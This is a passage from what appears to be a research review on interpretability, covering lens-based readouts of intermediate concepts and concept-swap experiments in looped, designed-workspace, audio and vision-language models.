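The main test had 2,400 two-hop prompts with an intermediate concept of two to four tokens. Concept Lens placed the right concept in the top ten at some layer of the band for 36.6 per cent of prompts, averaged over the five models. With the R-lens, a variant of the J-lens that reads early layers better, the figure was 54.5 per cent. Anthropic's template lens reached only 21.7 per cent, mainly because its fixed list of 38,400 concepts contained just a quarter of the targets. Randomly shuffled rankings almost never succeeded, even though a wide band offers many chances.

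Most failures occurred in the first step, where the model's list of suggested phrases didn't include the right one. When the experimenters added it, the version based on the J-lens ranked it in the top ten 80 to 99 per cent of the time.

The model sees the original prompt when it suggests phrases, so it might work out "black hole" from the clues without using the activation. To test for this, Gong and colleagues kept the candidates fixed and substituted the activation from a paired prompt about a different concept. The ranking moved towards the other concept. They also swapped concept vectors and counted a success when the new answer entered the top ten and the old one left it. This is more lenient than Anthropic's criterion for Claude's two-hop answers, which required the new answer to rank first. With the J-lens version, swaps succeeded in 59 per cent of trials on Llama-3.3-70B and in 38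 to 44 per cent on three of the other models, but in only 16 per cent on Qwen3.6-27B. Random directions succeeded in less than 2 per cent.

Longer phrases can also reveal more than the name of an intermediate object. Gong and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B two puzzles about ages, one of them contradictory. The model answered both with "Noor is the youngest", but the readout favoured "contradiction between the statements" for the contradictory puzzle and "youngest person" for the other. This example included no swap, so it doesn't establish that the model used the contradiction it had apparently detected.

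### Running the same layers several times

The division into early, middle and late layers assumes that information passes through each layer once. Looped transformers run the same layers repeatedly before producing a token, which also brings them closer to the feedback in the brain that global workspace theory relies on. Wang and Reid studied two of them:

- Ouro-2.6B runs all its 48 layers four times. Its training required a usable next-token prediction at the end of every loop.
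- Huginn-0125 has two opening layers, a block of four that it ran 16 times in these experiments, and two closing layers. The block receives the encoded prompt again on every repetition, and training required a prediction only at the end.

They treated each run of a layer as a separate layer, which gives depths of 192 and 68. A J-lens aimed at Ouro's final output then showed mostly punctuation in the first three loops. This was a fault of the lens, since meaningful words appeared from the second loop onward when Wang and Reid fitted a separate lens to the end of each loop. Across many layers, the effect of a small change depends so much on the prompt that most of it cancels in the average, as Ostrow and colleagues' analysis of the lens suggests it would. A readout with no meaningful words may therefore only mean that the layer being read is too far from the lens's target.

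With the separate lenses, Ouro has four middle bands, one in each loop. Layers 24 to 40 (50 to 83 per cent of the way through a loop) hold moderately more J-lens concepts than the other layers. For the words tracked on one prompt, the last loop averaged 22 per layer inside the band and 17 outside. On a riddle about the currency of the country shaped like a boot, the first loop's band showed only "boots", "footwear" and "shoe". "Italy" appeared in the second loop's band and remained in the later loops.

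Wang and Reid conclude that Ouro converts its state into something close to output tokens at the end of each loop, then builds the concept "Italy" again in the next loop rather than simply carrying it between bands. "Italy" was readable on both sides of a loop boundary, but the average linear map across that boundary lost the concept. In Qwen3.6-27B, a map spanning 39 layers preserved it.

Swaps support this account. Wang and Reid repeated Anthropic's test of flexible reuse, with these results:

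| Model and layers changed | New answer in first place |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, layers 24–48 | 42% |
| Ouro, loops 2 to 4 | 38% |
| Ouro, loop 2 only | 21% |
| Ouro, loop 3 only | 29% |
| Ouro, loop 4 only | 25% |
| Huginn, last repetitions | 13% |

When a swap in loop 2 alone failed, the new answer typically reached rank 7 at the end of that loop, then fell to rank 44 by the end of loop 4 while the old answer returned to the top. The later loops had recomputed the original concept from the prompt. For the same reason, removing a single concept in loop 2 left all 42 answers unchanged. But when Wang and Reid removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position in that loop, only 6 of the 42 answers stayed the same. Ouro can restore one missing concept, but apparently not most of what the band holds.

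Huginn has no band at a fixed depth. Each lens works only in the one or two repetitions before the point it is aimed at, so the readable region moves with the lens. When Huginn was asked for the capital of the country famous for sushi, "Tokyo" appeared by the second or third repetition and stayed readable through all 16. Huginn needs to receive the prompt again at each repetition to keep the answer readable. When Wang and Reid cut off that input after the eighth repetition, the answer's typical rank fell from 11 to 2,749 within one repetition, and then to about 40,000, no better than chance. When they substituted another prompt's encoding, Huginn answered the other prompt in all 30 trials, even with only four repetitions left.

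Two of the properties reported for Claude look quite different in these models. In Anthropic's test with mixed inputs, Qwen3.6-27B went from 10 to 90 per cent of the switch over a change of only 0.10 in the mixture. The same shift took a change of 0.55 in Ouro and 0.76 in Huginn, so the two models with built-in recurrence switched least sharply. In the test with implanted thoughts, Ouro named the implanted concept as its top answer 31 per cent of the time. Huginn and Qwen3.6-27B never did, although replacing the word they were already about to say with a different one often made them report the new word.

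Wang and Reid suggest that naming an implanted concept depends on training every loop to make predictions. This is only a guess, because there is just one model of each kind and the models also differ in size, data and ability. Huginn answered only 25 of 90 two-hop questions correctly before any intervention, which limits what can be inferred from its failures. The clearest result is that a middle band need not belong to particular physical layers, since in Ouro a band forms before each point where the model must produce a prediction.

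### A workspace with an off switch

In a transformer trained on text, researchers have to find the workspace before they can test it, and information can always bypass it through the residual stream. He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, avoided both problems by building a language model of 6.9 million parameters whose parts can exchange information only through a built-in workspace.

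The model reads short descriptions of who holds which object and where each person is. One module can read only the first kind of fact and another only the second. Two more modules read no facts and merely compete for the workspace. The modules exchange messages over four rounds before each output token. In round r, each module e writes a message p_e, and all of them receive the same weighted mixture in the next round:

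b_(r+1) = Σ_e π_e p_e

The weights π_e are learned, and one option is to send nothing. "Where is Jeff?" requires only one kind of fact, while "Where is the football?" requires both, because the model has to find out who holds the football and then where that person is.

The four main models answered 98 per cent of the combined questions correctly. Setting every received message to zero lowered their accuracy by 69 to 78 percentage points on these questions and by at most 2.3 points on questions about a single fact. In four models trained on a quarter as many groups of examples, the same change lowered accuracy by 41 to 52 points on combined questions and by 0.4 to 1.4 points on single-fact questions.

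This looks like the selectivity that Anthropic reported for Claude, but He and Wu argue that such a loss shows only that information passes through the workspace. The module that stores the holders might send "Jeff", leaving the other module to look up Jeff's location. Or the message might contain the final answer, which the receiving module passes on. Switching off the workspace would harm both systems equally.

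They separated these possibilities by transplanting one message between two descriptions:

- In the original description, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital.
- In the other, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen.

If the transplanted message has no effect on the receiving module, the answer remains "room". If the module outputs the other description's answer, the result is "kitchen". If it combines "Bill" from the message with its own facts, the answer is "hospital". The main models gave this third kind of answer in 97.2 per cent of 2,048 cases, compared with 0.4 per cent without a transplant.

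He and Wu then found that the message works by changing what the receiving module looks up. When they kept the transplant in place but restored only the queries that the module uses to search its own facts, the original answer returned in 2,047 cases. When they installed only the altered queries, without the transplanted message, they reproduced the transplant's result equally often.

Models with similar architectures don't always learn to work this way. Two models that differed only in their training data both answered nearly every question, and both failed with the workspace off. A standard transplant, with no separate "hospital" answer, also gave identical results for them. But the full test showed that one passed on finished answers and the other combined facts. A model of another design had a workspace, a single module that could read everything, but hardly used it. The model still got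 2,017 of 2,048 answers right with the module's messages set to zero.

The accuracy lost when a workspace is switched off can overstate or understate how much a model relies on it. With the workspace off, the main models scored 21 to 27 per cent on combined questions, although an ideal guesser with only the receiver's facts would have scored 46 to 53 per cent. Part of the loss therefore came from disrupting the model rather than from withholding information. The same may be true of the heavy ablation of Claude's J-space. In two models with a second route between modules, switching off the workspace reduced the number of correct answers by only 22 and 6 out of 512, but transplants still changed many more answers than random noise did. When another route can replace the workspace, a small loss therefore doesn't prove that the model doesn't use it.

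Experimenters know every path that information can take in a designed workspace, so they can use one to learn which experiments can identify real use. But He and Wu chose the modules, the competition and the broadcast in advance, and included word representations in the messages, so their model can't show that training on ordinary text produces a workspace or makes it close to words. The model also has no counterpart to Claude's layer bands, because its modules repeat the same steps in every round.

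Some of the Claude results show more than a loss of accuracy. For instance, one swap from France to China changed the answers to several different questions, which a single finished answer in the J-space could not explain. But He and Wu's test of the queries requires knowing which components look up each fact, and the experiments on Claude have not identified them. He and Wu ran a version of the test in an ordinary transformer, Qwen2.5-1.5B, by choosing a task where the receiver was easy to find. The model first generated a name and later looked up that name in a table of codes. Transplanting the name's representation raised the number of combined answers from 12 to 71 out of 128. In 70 of the 72 outputs that changed, restoring the original attention to the table undid the change, and installing the altered attention alone reproduced it.

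## An audio language model: Qwen3-Omni listening to speech and sounds

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from models processing text. In August 2026, Fan and colleagues, at Amazon and the University of Illinois, looked for a middle band of layers with readable words in Qwen3-Omni when it was given audio recordings. Qwen3-Omni is an open-weight model from Alibaba that accepts text, sound, images and video. Some recordings were speech, but others contained only a lion's roar or a passing train, with no words for the model to repeat.

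### How sound enters a text model

According to the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025), the model first converts a recording into a spectrogram, a table of the sound's energy in 128 frequency channels with a new column every 10 milliseconds. An audio encoder with about 0.6 billion parameters compresses this table to one vector for every 80 milliseconds, so a four-second clip becomes 50 vectors. These vectors take up positions in the input sequence, as word tokens do, and pass through a 48-layer transformer called the Thinker, which generates the reply.

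The Thinker therefore never receives raw sound. Alibaba trained the encoder on 20 million hours of audio. Chinese and English speech with machine-made transcripts made up 80 per cent of it, speech recognition data in other languages 10 per cent, and general audio understanding data the remaining 10 per cent. With this training, the encoder probably passes on a lot of information about which words were spoken.

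Google's Gemma-4-12B has no audio encoder, so the work an encoder would do happens in layers that researchers can inspect. A single linear map turns each 40-millisecond slice of the waveform into a vector, and the model's 48 layers do the rest. In *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model*, Rahul, Shruthi and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier at each layer to identify which of 57 speech sounds was being spoken. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score rose from 0.04 at the input to a peak of 0.65 at layer 11 (23 per cent depth), then fell to 0.13 by layer 24. Pitch and loudness peaked earlier, at layers 4 and 5. Gemma seems to work out speech sounds in roughly the first quarter of its layers, which fits the idea of an early sensory band. In Qwen3-Omni, the encoder has already done much of this before the Thinker's first layer, so the early bands of the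 two models are not directly comparable.

### Reading words at the audio positions

Fan and colleagues applied the logit lens at every audio position and every layer of the Thinker. For a multiple-choice question, they took the first token of each option and found its best rank among the 152,064 tokens in the vocabulary, across all audio positions and all layers in a band. They counted the option with the best rank as the lens's answer. They used the best rank rather than an average because the relevant concept typically appeared at only 4 to 30 per cent of the audio positions, so averaging would have hidden the signal.

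The recording comes before the question and the options in the input, and each position in the Thinker can attend only to itself and earlier positions. At the audio positions, the Thinker therefore can't be copying a word from the question or the options.

Fan and colleagues' main example is a clip with a question about which president was forced to resign. When asked to transcribe the clip, Qwen3-Omni produced a few meaningless fragments. When asked to describe it, the model mentioned a president, a politician and a senator, but not Watergate or Nixon. But in the readout, "water" and "gate" ranked first at neighbouring audio positions. "Scandal" also ranked first, and "president" and "Nixon" reached first place around the start of the middle band. They interpret this as a hidden chain of reasoning from the event to the person.

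They call a second clip, about the Kennedy assassination, a partial case. The question asks for a US city, which is Dallas. "Assassination" was the top word across the middle band, but the model's own transcript includes "the assassination of President John F.", so that word came directly from the audio. Only "Kennedy" goes beyond the transcript. It appeared in the last few layers, where next-word predictions are expected, and it is the obvious word after "President John F." "Dallas" was among the printed options and became the top word only in the late layers, at the position just before the model's answer.

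The results for non-speech clips are more convincing in one respect, because transcription can't explain them. A roar produced "lions" at layer 19, a train produced "rail" at the same layer, and the crack of a whip produced the Chinese word for whip at layer 32. Across ten clips, words for the right answer appeared in 1 to 34 per cent of the middle-band readouts, while ten unrelated words such as "banana" and "umbrella" appeared in 0.12 per cent. One of the unrelated words, "trumpet", appeared more often on the whip clip, perhaps because the two sounds start in a similar way.

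Related concepts sometimes also appeared. On a skateboard clip, the readout at one audio position went from "rolling" to "skateboard" and then, more weakly, to "skiing". Similarly, in Claude, the word "shark" brought up "whale" and "ocean". Fan and colleagues checked whether such words rise together only because their unembedding vectors are similar. In five of six cases, the related word was not among the 100 nearest neighbours of the word that had brought it up.

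These examples are all hand-picked. In most of the non-speech clips, the readable word is also the answer, so these clips show that Qwen3-Omni can recognise a sound before it answers, but not that it reasons through an unspoken step.

### Inference or transcription

The case for hidden reasoning therefore depends mainly on the Nixon clip, and in particular on whether anyone in it says "Watergate". Fan and colleagues acknowledge that a failed transcription doesn't prove that nobody does. The readout also has "water" and "gate" side by side, as one would expect if someone said the word. And "scandal" ranked first from the earliest layers, before the band where the reasoning is supposed to happen.

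Other research makes silent transcription a serious alternative. In *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (2026), Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues gave the smaller Qwen2.5-Omni-3B videos with the wrong soundtrack and asked it to describe both the picture and the sound. Another language model scored how well the captions covered the sounds. The captions scored 23 per cent, while words read out at the audio positions with the logit lens scored 61.4 per cent. The comparison favours the readouts somewhat, since a loose collection of words can earn credit without forming a correct description, but the readouts often included sounds that the caption left out. Qwen3-Omni might likewise have represented the word "Watergate" internally without writing it.

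Sternberg, Maimon and Adi (2026), in *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text*, studied transcription directly. Their models represent speech as discrete sound tokens and learn from sentences that mix written and spoken words. In a 28-layer model based on Llama 3.2, the logit lens favoured sound tokens up to layer 2, text tokens from there to layer 25, and sound tokens again at the end. Although the training included no transcription task, on 282 short spoken prompts the word being spoken appeared in the lens's top ten at some layer about 62 per cent of the time, and the next word did so 24 per cent of the time.

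Two other methods gave similar results. The latent lens, which compares an activation with the same model's activations for written words and so doesn't use the unembedding, found 68 per cent of the spoken words. A trained classifier found 88 per cent. Words of similar frequency that weren't spoken scored much lower with all three methods.

Sternberg and colleagues also found words that nobody had said. At the end of prompts such as "The capital of the United Kingdom is", the right answer appeared in the top ten in about 42 per cent of cases. A speech model can therefore transcribe and predict in the same layers, and the researchers found no consistent order between the two. In *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* (2026), "con" and "cons" appeared in a model's intermediate layers just after the word "and" in speech about pros and cons. The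 words on the Nixon clip could also be a mixture of transcribed words and predictions of the next ones.

The experiments on speech tokens also bear on why a middle band might consist of words. These models had just heard speech and were about to continue in speech, so neither their immediate input nor their output explains the text in between. Training does explain it, at least in part. Sternberg and colleagues retrained the Llama model in several ways and measured how often the spoken word reached the top ten:

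| Starting point | Training data | Spoken word in top ten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained text model | speech, text and one-third mixed sentences | 49% |
| Trained text model | speech and text, never in the same sentence | 4% |
| Random weights | speech, text and one-third mixed sentences | 2% |

A model needed both training on text and training that encouraged it to connect text with sound. The rate fell to 3 per cent when mixed sentences made up five-sixths of the data, so more mixing wasn't always better.

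To test whether speech models depend on their hidden text, Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, took nine layers of Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio and removed the directions that best predicted the text. Accuracy fell to almost zero on every task, while removing the same number of random directions lowered Ultravox's accuracy on classifying news stories only from 83 to 79 per cent. But guessing among the four news categories would give 25 per cent, so a score near zero suggests that the models had stopped giving usable answers. The result therefore overstates how much the tasks themselves depend on a transcript.

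### Chinese words from English recordings

For a music clip, Fan and colleagues found the word "music" in five languages in the middle band (English, Chinese, Spanish, German and Italian). They then tallied the top-ranked words in 863,770 middle-band readouts from 948 clips with English recordings and questions, keeping only real words. English made up 52.6 per cent of these words and Chinese 38.5 per cent, while no other language exceeded 4.3 per cent.

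Some common Chinese characters might rank highly in the logit lens whatever the input. To check this, Fan and colleagues compared different kinds of clips. The Chinese word for music ranked first on 30 per cent of the music clips but on only 6 per cent of the others, and Chinese words for birds were 9 to 20 times as common on birdsong as on other clips. So at least these words depend on the sound, but the check doesn't show how much of the 38.5 per cent consists of such words and how much would appear whatever the input. Selvakumar and colleagues also saw Chinese words for a horse, a keyboard and a door at the audio positions of Qwen2.5-Omni, which they attribute to the large amount of Chinese text in its training.

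The result resembles Llama-2's English readings for Chinese words, except that two languages dominate instead of one. It is evidence against a simple form of transcription, since a transcript of an English recording would be in English. The model could still be recognising a spoken word and representing its meaning in a form close to several languages at once.

### Hearing a clip and reading its description

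A recording also contains information that a transcript leaves out, such as who is speaking and in what tone. To test for this information, Fan and colleagues ran Qwen3-Omni twice on each clip, once with the recording and once with the model's own written description of it, which they had made exclude emotion. When the model was given the recording of a roar, "lion" appeared throughout the middle band and the model answered correctly. When it was given the description instead, "lion" was almost absent except where it was printed as an answer option, and the model answered "wolf".

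In 27 clips where the two runs disagreed, the speaker's correct role, such as "priest", was readable 24 times with the recording and 19 times with the description. Of 39 emotions readable with the recording, 33 were missing with the description. The emotion comparison is partly circular, because the descriptions omitted emotion by design. The accuracy scores are better evidence that the sound adds information. On 1,000 questions from MMAU, a benchmark of sound, speech and music, the model scored 7.6 percentage points higher with recordings than with descriptions, and 11.1 points higher on the questions about sounds.

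Speech has no such advantage when the words contain all the relevant information. Qwen3-Omni answered trivia questions at least as well when it read them as when it heard them. Fan and colleagues examined 87 questions that the model answered correctly when written and incorrectly when spoken. The answer was readable in the middle band 83 per cent of the time for the written questions and 62 per cent for the spoken ones. So the model sometimes had the right answer available when it heard a question and still replied incorrectly.

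### Replacing the recording

The waveform-swap control is a broader test. Fan and colleagues kept the question and options the same but replaced the recording with silence or a different clip from the same category. If the lens still picked the right option, something other than the original sound must have been responsible.

They ran the test on 140 MMAU clips, 83 of sounds and 57 of speech, chosen so that the first token of the answer distinguished it from the other options. They also corrected for the right answer appearing more often in some positions than in others, so chance is 25 per cent. The table gives the lens's accuracy in each band.

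| Band | Real clip | Silence | Mismatched clip | Real minus silence | Real minus mismatched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 41.0% | 38.0% | 31.8% | 3.0 | 9.2 |
| Middle | 40.0% | 21.8% | 32.2% | 18.2 | 7.8 |
| Late | 48.9% | 34.7% | 26.3% | 14.2 | 22.6 |

Fan and colleagues base their case for a middle band on the difference in accuracy between the real clip and silence, which grows from 3.0 percentage points in the early band to 18.2 in the middle band. The difference grows because accuracy with silence falls from 38.0 to 21.8 per cent, while accuracy with the real clip does not rise.

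It is also unclear what the score for silence measures. Fan and colleagues describe it as a text prior, a guess based on the printed options. But the options come after the audio, so they cannot affect the Thinker's activations at the audio positions, and a silent clip contains no information about the question. The lens can then rank one option above the others only because it tends to rank that word higher in general. The silence score of 38.0 per cent in the early band would mean that the right answers happened to be words the lens ranks higher there. The fall in the middle band could reflect a change in which words the lens tends to rank higher, with no change in the model's information about the sound.

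A mismatched clip is a better control than a silent one because it contains sound. It also has nearly as many audio positions as the real clip (44 on average, compared with 48), whereas the silent clips had fewer positions and therefore fewer chances of a good rank. With this control, the gap is 9.2 points in the early band, 7.8 in the middle and 22.6 in the late band, so the middle band does not stand out. The difference between the early and middle bands is about two of the 140 clips, so they are best treated as equal. The middle gap is statistically significant (p = 0.015), which supports the more modest claim that the readout depends on the particular sound.

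The real and silent conditions first differ reliably at about 12 per cent depth. Of the 49 depths tested, including the input, 37 showed a significant difference. These were 9 of the 17 early depths, 18 of the 22 middle depths and all 10 late depths. The sound affects the readout from well before the middle band through to the output.

Someone looking only at the top of the list would also miss most of these readings. The correct answer's median rank was 2,297 with the real clip, 5,040 with the mismatched one and 26,241 with silence. The real clip typically moves the answer well up the list, but a word in 2,297th place isn't readable the way "spider" was in Claude.

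Fan and colleagues repeated the test on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a 28-layer model that runs its whole network for every token, while Qwen3-Omni runs only selected parts. The gap between the real clip and silence was again small in the early band and large in the middle. This shows that the pattern isn't specific to one design, but the repeat test relies on the same doubtful baseline, and both models come from the same developer.

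### Patching and deleting layers

Fan and colleagues used activation patching to test whether the model draws on the information at the audio positions. They chose ten clips for which Qwen3-Omni answered correctly with the sound and wrongly with the spectrogram blanked. For each clip, they copied activations at the audio positions from the normal run into the blanked run, one band at a time.

| Patched band | Clips with the right answer restored | Share of the lost score recovered |
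| --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 10 of 10 | 95.7% |
| Middle | 9 of 10 | 89.1% |
| Late | 0 of 10 | 4.8% |

The early patch was almost certain to work, because it restores the sound near the start of the Thinker and every later layer then processes it as usual. The middle patch works for much the same reason, as long as the information needed for the answer has not yet been copied from the audio positions. Only the late result helps narrow down where in the model the audio positions stop mattering. Restoring the sound in the last fifth of the layers is too late, presumably because the information has already moved to the text positions. Consistent with this, a patch at the text positions in the middle band restored 9 of the 10 answers.

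Chen, Huang and Lee (2026), in *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models*, studied the same transfer at the text positions. They replaced the recording with silence and restored only the activations at those positions, one layer at a time. Restoring a layer can help only if the text positions have received information from the sound by that layer, so the test shows when the information arrives. In Qwen-Audio and Qwen2-Audio, two older models, the effect was almost absent in the early layers and rose sharply somewhere between layers 18 and 31. In the DeSTA models it grew gradually and levelled off after layer 15, while in Voxtral it peaked earlier than in the other two families. The depth at which sound reaches the text positions evidently varies between audio models.

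In all of these models, restoring the last token before the answer had the largest effect. *VocalGrad* (2026) reports a similar pattern from trained classifiers. In the deeper layers, task-relevant information gathers at the end of the question and where the answer begins. Some of this information reaches the text earlier. *On Temporal Binding in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) used 30-second recordings containing two sounds and tried to recover when each had occurred. At intermediate layers, the activations at a sound's name gave that sound's time to within about 3.5 to 4 seconds, and the other sound's time less accurately.

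Fan and colleagues also deleted the Thinker's layers one at a time and measured accuracy on 40 clips. Removing the first layer lowered accuracy by 65 percentage points. Removing any single interior layer lowered it by at most 10 points, or four clips, and the average loss within each band was at most one point, excluding the first layer. On the Kennedy clip, "assassination" still formed at the audio positions unless they removed the first or second layer, and the model still gave a valid answer unless they removed the last. These results broadly match what Lad and colleagues found in text models, and here too deleting layers is a poor test of whether the model needs a particular concept.

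### Earlier and later readings in other audio models

The first study to follow sounds through an audio language model with the logit lens put their recognition much later. Yang, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *AudioLens*, tested DeSTA2, Qwen-Audio and Qwen2-Audio, each with 32 layers, on four questions: the speaker's gender, language and emotion, and which animal was making a sound. There were 500 recordings for each. The prompts ended with a phrase such as "The speaker's gender is", and the lens read the final "is". At each layer, Yang and colleagues recorded how often the right label ranked above the other possible labels. They then averaged the layer numbers, giving more weight to layers that did better and none to those near chance:

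ℓ* = Σ s_ℓ ℓ / Σ s_ℓ

where s_ℓ is how far layer ℓ's accuracy exceeds a threshold of 1.2 times chance. The results below give ℓ* as depth, with the model's final accuracy in brackets.

| Model | Gender | Language | Animal | Emotion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeSTA2 | 75% (85%) | 82% (92%) | 86% (19%) | 90% (34%) |
| Qwen-Audio | 80% (67%) | 87% (89%) | 90% (68%) | 97% (43%) |
| Qwen2-Audio | 76% (86%) | 89% (90%) | 88% (89%) | 93% (64%) |

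Most of these depths are beyond the range that Fan and colleagues call the middle, but the two studies read different positions. The model has to produce the answer at the last token, so the right label is bound to become prominent there in the late layers. Fan and colleagues read the audio positions, where the model doesn't have to produce anything yet. In their Kennedy clip, "assassination" is readable at the audio positions from about 8 per cent depth, while "Dallas" emerges at the answer position only near the output.

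Yang and colleagues found that attributes that emerged in earlier layers tended to be recognised more accurately. In DeSTA2 the correlation between depth and accuracy was −0.75. In the two Qwen models it was significant only after they left out gender, which followed a different pattern. When a model answered wrongly, the right label often rose in the middle layers and then sank. Adding the activation from such a layer to the one five layers later raised DeSTA2's accuracy on animals by 16.3 per cent of its original score, with no retraining, so the later layers had been losing information that the model could have used.

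In another test, they prevented the last token from attending to the recording, so that it could get audio information only through earlier text tokens. Accuracy usually dropped considerably, so these models apparently draw on the audio positions directly when they answer. They might be retrieving acoustic detail or a concept such as "dog" that has already formed there, and the test doesn't distinguish between the two.

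The depth at which words appear also depends on how strict the criterion is. Selvakumar and colleagues read the audio positions, as Fan and colleagues did, but looked only at the top-ranked word, and found meaningful words mainly in the last five layers. An answer that rises from 20,000th to 2,000th place can outrank the other three options and still be far from first. This probably explains much of the disagreement between the two studies, although the smaller model and the accompanying video may also contribute.

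Information about speech can be available before the first readable word appears. In Qwen2-Audio, Billa trained a classifier that recovered about half of the characters in the transcript from the first layer onward, but the logit lens showed almost no transcript words until around layer 20. The encoder had supplied the text in a form that the unembedding couldn't decode. In Ultravox, almost no text was recoverable at first, and the language model built it up internally, so the division of work between encoder and language model varies across models.

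### What a Jacobian lens could add

Fan and colleagues describe the logit lens as a substitute for the J-lens that takes less compute, and they expect it to miss concepts more often than it shows ones that aren't there. In an example from Wang and Reid, Qwen3.6-27B was writing about the thud of a boot against a sphere while avoiding the word "ball". At layer 42 of 64, the J-lens gave the unnamed sport a probability of 0.54, while the logit lens showed only bits of punctuation. If Qwen3-Omni behaves similarly, its middle band could contain far more than these readings suggest, including the intermediate steps for which the Nixon clip gives only weak evidence. But a better lens might also find those concepts in the early band, which would weaken the case for a distinct middle band.

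The middle band's boundaries are another problem. Fan and colleagues took 35 to 80 per cent from the Claude research and fixed it before looking at their own data, so they could not choose a range to suit their results. But Anthropic's paper places the band at 38 to 92 per cent, and *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) takes the same figures from it. In a 48-layer model, that band would run to about layer 44 and include more than half the layers Fan and colleagues call late. Since the late band has by far the largest gap over mismatched clips, moving the boundary might make the middle look stronger.

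Fan and colleagues' timing of errors is hard to reconcile with either range. In 73 clips that Qwen3-Omni answered correctly from the recording but wrongly from its own description, the wrong concept typically took the lead at 12 per cent depth, and in 46 it did so within the early band. If those readings are right, the model's answer is often set before the supposed workspace begins. If early logit-lens readings are too noisy to trust, as they say, the 12 per cent figure is unreliable too.

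As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have used the J-lens on an audio model, although *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* applies it to nine vision-language models. Audio researchers have continued to use other readouts. For instance, *From Attention to Semantics* (2026) uses the latent lens to investigate why models report sounds that aren't in a recording. Alibaba has replaced the model that Fan and colleagues studied with Qwen3.5-Omni. According to the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), the new model's encoder produces one vector for every 160 milliseconds, so each audio position covers twice as much sound as in the old model.

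The J-lens would give a better readout and also let researchers swap one concept for another at the audio positions. Fan and colleagues patched whole activations, which carry a recording's pitch, rhythm and loudness along with any concept. With the J-lens, researchers could swap only "lion" for "wolf" while Qwen3-Omni processes a roar, then ask a question whose answer is neither word. This would test whether the model reasons with the concept that the lens reads. The closest experiment so far is Wu and colleagues' mammal test on SALMONN.

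## Vision-language models: from image patches to answers

Most vision-language models take in pictures much as Qwen3-Omni takes in sound. A vision encoder divides the picture into small patches and computes a vector for each one. A connector converts these vectors into a form that the decoder, a text model, can process. The decoder reads them along with the question and writes the answer. Unlike audio researchers, researchers who study vision-language models have already used the Jacobian lens on them and swapped concepts inside them. The most extensive study is *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, by Jiahao Huang and Jun Wang (November 2026).

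### Logit-lens readings of image patches

Earlier work relied on the logit lens. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, applied it to LLaVA-1.5, which turns each picture into 576 patch vectors. They used 170 photographs, each containing a fairly large object. At the best layer for each photograph, the top word was the object's name at 23.7 per cent of the object's patches. That layer was on average 25.7 of 33, or 78 per cent of the way through the model. In Qwen2-VL-2B, the share was 6.5 per cent and the best layer was 87 per cent of the way through. Some readings were more specific than a name, such as "diam" on a sweater with a diamond pattern.

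Neo and colleagues also tested whether the decoder depends on these patches. They replaced the vectors at an object's patches and their immediate neighbours with an average patch vector. LLaVA then gave wrong answers to 87 per cent of the object questions it had previously answered correctly. Replacing a slightly larger number of random patches changed none of the answers.

They then stopped the last token before the answer from attending to the object's patches. Blocking this attention in the first ten layers had no effect, but blocking it in layers 15 to 24 lowered performance to 82 per cent of the original. Performance was still 67 per cent of the original when they blocked it in every layer, so other tokens must pass on much of the information.

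*Encoded but Unused* (2026) reports the same pattern in image patches showing a plate. The logit lens showed nothing useful in the early layers, and "plate", "white" and "round" appeared only from the middle layers onward. But the logit lens also missed early concepts in text models, so these readings don't establish what the first half of the decoder contains.

### One lens for the encoder and one for the decoder

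Huang and Wang call their method the Multimodal Concept Lens. Its decoder half is a J-lens with two changes. First, they average over image, text and template tokens (formatting markers around the user's message) separately and give the three averages equal weight. A picture can fill hundreds of positions in the input, while the question fills perhaps twenty and the template perhaps ten, so a plain average over positions would give 600 image tokens 95 per cent of the weight. Second, they measure effects only on the final layer's text positions, since the model produces no output at image positions.

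The encoder half works in the same way but starts further back. Backpropagation runs from the decoder's final layer through the whole decoder and the connector to a layer of the encoder. For encoder layer ℓ the lens is

J_ℓ = average over examples and patches p of Σ_q ∂h_(final, q) / ∂h_(ℓ, p)

where q runs over the text positions. Multiplying an encoder vector by this matrix gives a vector of the decoder's size, which the decoder's unembedding can score as words.

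Read directly, image positions give much the same words for every picture, such as "photo" and "image". Huang and Wang assume that the states for all pictures share a large common component that hides the object's name. They estimate it as the average state μ_ℓ over ordinary photographs and subtract it before reading:

score(w) = u_w · norm(J_ℓ (h_ℓ − μ_ℓ))

Here u_w is the row of the unembedding for word w. At decoder layer 32 of Qwen3-VL-8B, when the state was averaged over all image positions, the subtraction raised the number of pictures with the object's name in the top ten from 1 to 89 out of 128. When Huang and Wang instead took each word's highest score at any single position, the subtraction lowered the number from 8 to 2. The improvement therefore depends on combining averaging and subtraction, and it reflects how a picture differs from an average photograph more than what the lens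 finds in the picture's own activations.

Other researchers needed a similar correction in *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026). The logit lens initially decoded late-layer image positions as punctuation and articles. Removing a component common to text produced words such as "bench" and "refrigerator" instead.

The encoder lens can't show that vision has its own workspace. An encoder has no vocabulary, so the words in the readout come from an encoder vector's later effect on the text decoder. If "bicycle" ranks high, the encoder's state contains something that the decoder tends to turn into that word, but the encoder itself may never use bicycle as a concept. The readout also omits visual details that don't affect the choice of words. Huang and Wang's swaps change only the decoder, so they don't test what the encoder does with its readable content.

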